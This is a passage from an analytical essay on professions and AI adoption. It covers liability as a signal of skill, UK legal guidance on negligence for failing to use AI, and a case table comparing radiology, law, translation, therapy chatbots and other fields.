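Another explanation is that clients pay professionals to be accountable for the result. *AI will not kill all the lawyers*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that an AI system can draft an argument but can't take responsibility for it, and calls law "a responsibility profession". This is also the kind of new claim that Abbott's theory predicts, since it redefines lawyers' work as something a machine can't do.

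Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, explains how a promise to pay for mistakes could help clients choose. AI makes everyone's work look equally good, so a client can't tell which provider would notice when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI gets 10 jobs in every 100 wrong. A skilled reviewer catches eight of the mistakes and a poor one catches two. Each considers offering €10,000 for any mistake that gets through, and clients will pay €500 more per job for that promise. Over 100 jobs:

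| | Extra fees | Expected payouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewer | €50,000 | €20,000 | Gains €30,000 |
| Poor reviewer | €50,000 | €80,000 | Loses €30,000 |

Only the skilled reviewer can afford to make the promise, so the promise tells clients who is skilled.

The promise to pay tells clients less if they can't always prove who was at fault. If they can prove it only half the time, the poor reviewer expects to pay €40,000 and makes a profit, as the good one does. The promise would have to double to €20,000 to restore the difference between them, but British and American courts can refuse to enforce a payment out of proportion to the client's interest. Bauer looked at five occupations in each country and found that the promise could show clients who is good in only two of the ten combinations, British software development and British audit. These results come from a model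 with assumed values, and Bauer runs a compliance consultancy. If they are roughly right, clients in most professions have someone to sue but can't use liability to judge who is good.

Bauer's model also implies that people need more practice as AI improves, because it assumes they learn only from the AI's failures. If AI were wrong in 10% of cases, radiologists would have to work through 92% of cases themselves to keep their skill. The assumption is probably too strict, since radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's answer can also learn when the AI agrees with them.

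In England, a professional may soon be liable for not using AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that Vos chairs, published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't law, but the Taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier ones. As Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* explains, the test is whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism should have used AI in that situation. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the Taskforce's examples:

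- a radiologist who doesn't use an extremely effective tumour detector that was available at a reasonable cost
- an auditor who doesn't use AI on a business with too many transactions for people to review
- a solicitor who doesn't tell a client to consider AI for reviewing a large volume of documents.

The Taskforce also thinks that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent. A radiologist could therefore be liable either for ignoring a good tool or for trusting it too much. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that radiologists often can't tell when the tool is wrong.

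Doctors have some legal protection. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that the usual English test, whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, still applies. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors should have a duty to rely on AI that is more accurate on average only if institutions have endorsed it and it is transparent enough for doctors to make an informed judgement.

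Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that companies that make general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee. But according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. Having a professional to sue is therefore useful to clients mainly while AI works under that professional's supervision. If a company's system works alone and the company is insured, the client can hold the company responsible instead.

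### The cases side by side

| Case | Machine performance | Licence | Who can check the output | Who bears liability | Who pays | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical formulas | About 10% more accurate than clinicians | Not needed to apply a formula | Anyone with records of outcomes | Whoever makes the decision | The institution | Clinicians mostly kept their own judgement |
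| Leeds abdominal pain program | 91.8% right, against 79.6% for senior clinicians | Doctors still examined and treated | Surgeons, after operating | Treating doctor | Hospital | Did well in trials, never became routine |
| MYCIN | About as good as specialists | Doctors still prescribed | Specialists, who disagreed | Never tested | Nobody was selling it | Never in routine use |
| Sedasys | Better than the usual sedatives on blood oxygen | Drug label required anaesthesia training | Staff watching the patient | Unclear | Clinic, from a fixed fee | Withdrawn in 2016 |
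| Machine tools | Cut complex shapes from code | None | Anyone who can measure the part | Manufacturer | Air Force at first | Offices took over planning in many large factories |
| Colonoscopy software | Raises detection by about 8 points | Doctor does the examination | Doctor, who can't see what both missed | Doctor | Hospital or insurer | In use, with little evidence of lost skill |
| Radiology | 29% more cancers found with 44% fewer readings in Sweden | US public insurers require a doctor's reading | Radiologists, imperfectly | Radiologist | Insurers and public programmes | Radiologists' numbers and pay have grown |
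| Diagnosis by language models | 80% right on simulated emergency cases, against 47% for doctors | Diagnosis counts as practising medicine | Doctors, imperfectly | Doctor who signs | Insurers, if a clinician is involved | Doctors keep the final say |
| Prescriptions in Utah | Doctors agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | State waived its rules | Doctors and pharmacists | Company, with insurance | Patients | State has added more pilots |
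| Therapy chatbots | Therabot beat a waiting list | Some states reserve the work or title | Clients, with difficulty | Disputed in court | Users, little or nothing | Several bans, but general chatbots remain in use |
| Legal advice from chatbots | Little measured | US lawyers control advice on individual cases | Opponents and judges, afterwards | Disputed in court | Users, little or nothing | In wide use, with a lawsuit pending |
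| Garfield | Handles simple debt claims | Authorised as a law firm | Its solicitors | Its solicitors and insurer | Clients, from £2 | Authorised in 2025 |
| Lawyers' drafting | Law students did better work, but some tools invent cases | Lawyer must sign | Opponents and judges | Lawyer who signs | Clients | Lawyers use it, and courts fine some of them |
| Risk scores in court | Good in simulations, no gain in Wisconsin | Only a judge may decide | Nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done | Judge takes the public blame | Public | Judges often set them aside |
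| Translation | Fluent, with hidden errors | None for most work | Someone who reads both languages | Sworn translators, otherwise seldom anyone | Buyers, by the word | Lower pay and fewer jobs |
| Mathematics | Proved the Riemann hypothesis | None | Anyone with a proof checker | Nobody needs to | Universities, by salary | No clear job losses yet |

Good performance alone didn't get machines adopted. The formulas, the Leeds program and MYCIN did well in tests but changed little in practice, while much translation work went to software that was worse than a good translator. These cases contradict a simple reading of the Susskinds, in which clients switch to whatever is better or cheaper. The switch also has to benefit whoever makes the choice. Buyers of translation kept the savings from using software, whereas a clinic that chose Sedasys lost money.

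Utah's use of machines to prescribe supports the Susskinds more directly, because machines are taking over a task that doctors had always controlled. Diagnosis by language models and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis support their point about the AI Fallacy. Radiology contradicts Hinton's forecast but not the Susskinds', because they expected professionals to adapt in the medium term.

Autor and Thompson's theory fits part of the evidence on translation. Software took over the first draft, which was the harder part, and pay fell. The theory also predicts that more people will enter the job, but employment fell. The loss of tasks may have outweighed the easier entry. In radiology, pay and employment rose together, which fits neither half of the prediction, and growing demand for scans is the likely reason. The theory does better with the machinists, whose position depended on whether they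 still wrote the programs, but Kelley's surveys measured who wrote the programs, not what operators earned.

Mathematics fits Abbott's prediction best, followed by radiology and radiotherapy, where the professions took control of the new tools. Translation and machining fit it poorly. Translators can still describe their work as a craft, but most buyers won't pay for the difference, and machinists in large factories lost the planning work and gained nothing comparable.

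The evidence for Allensworth's view is mixed. Therapists' groups lobbied for laws that protect their work, and Illinois said openly that it wanted to protect jobs, but legislatures, not boards, passed those laws. Utah's Medical Licensing Board resisted, as she would expect, but had no power to stop the pilot. State bars have done little about ChatGPT's legal advice, and the lawsuit over it came from an insurance company. Anaesthesiologists fought Sedasys through their professional society, but the decision was the FDA's. Professions do defend their markets, but in these cases mostly by lobbying. Translation also shows a disadvantage of having no licence, since careful translators struggle to charge for their care.

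Liability explains lawyers' drafting well, because the court wants a named person to answer for the document. It also fits the cases of Garfield, sworn translation, and doctors who keep the final say over diagnoses and colonoscopies. Fear of public blame helps explain why judges set risk scores aside. Mathematicians differ because anyone can check a proof, so nobody needs to answer for it.

But liability can't explain why doctors didn't adopt the Leeds program, since they would have been just as responsible for the diagnosis either way. People who ask free chatbots for therapy or legal advice also have no one to hold responsible, though they may want someone and be unable to afford it. In Utah, the company's insurance may be enough for patients, and then a doctor's signature would add little.

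### Which cases got written about

These cases are a biased sample, because researchers and reporters write about a machine when somebody fights it, it fails after promising trials, or it does something astonishing. Occupations that adopted software without an argument are mostly missing. For example, the table has no row for tax preparation, though the Susskinds note that almost 48 million Americans were using online software instead of a traditional adviser to help file their taxes. Including such cases would probably make resistance look rarer and replacement more common. The Susskinds' own examples have the opposite bias, because they looked for professions that were changing.

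Most of the cases come from the United States and Britain, whose courts and insurers may not be typical. Some cases have had decades to settle, while the prescribing pilots and the Riemann proof are less than a year old. In radiology, licensing, payment rules, liability and a staff shortage all favoured the profession at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most.
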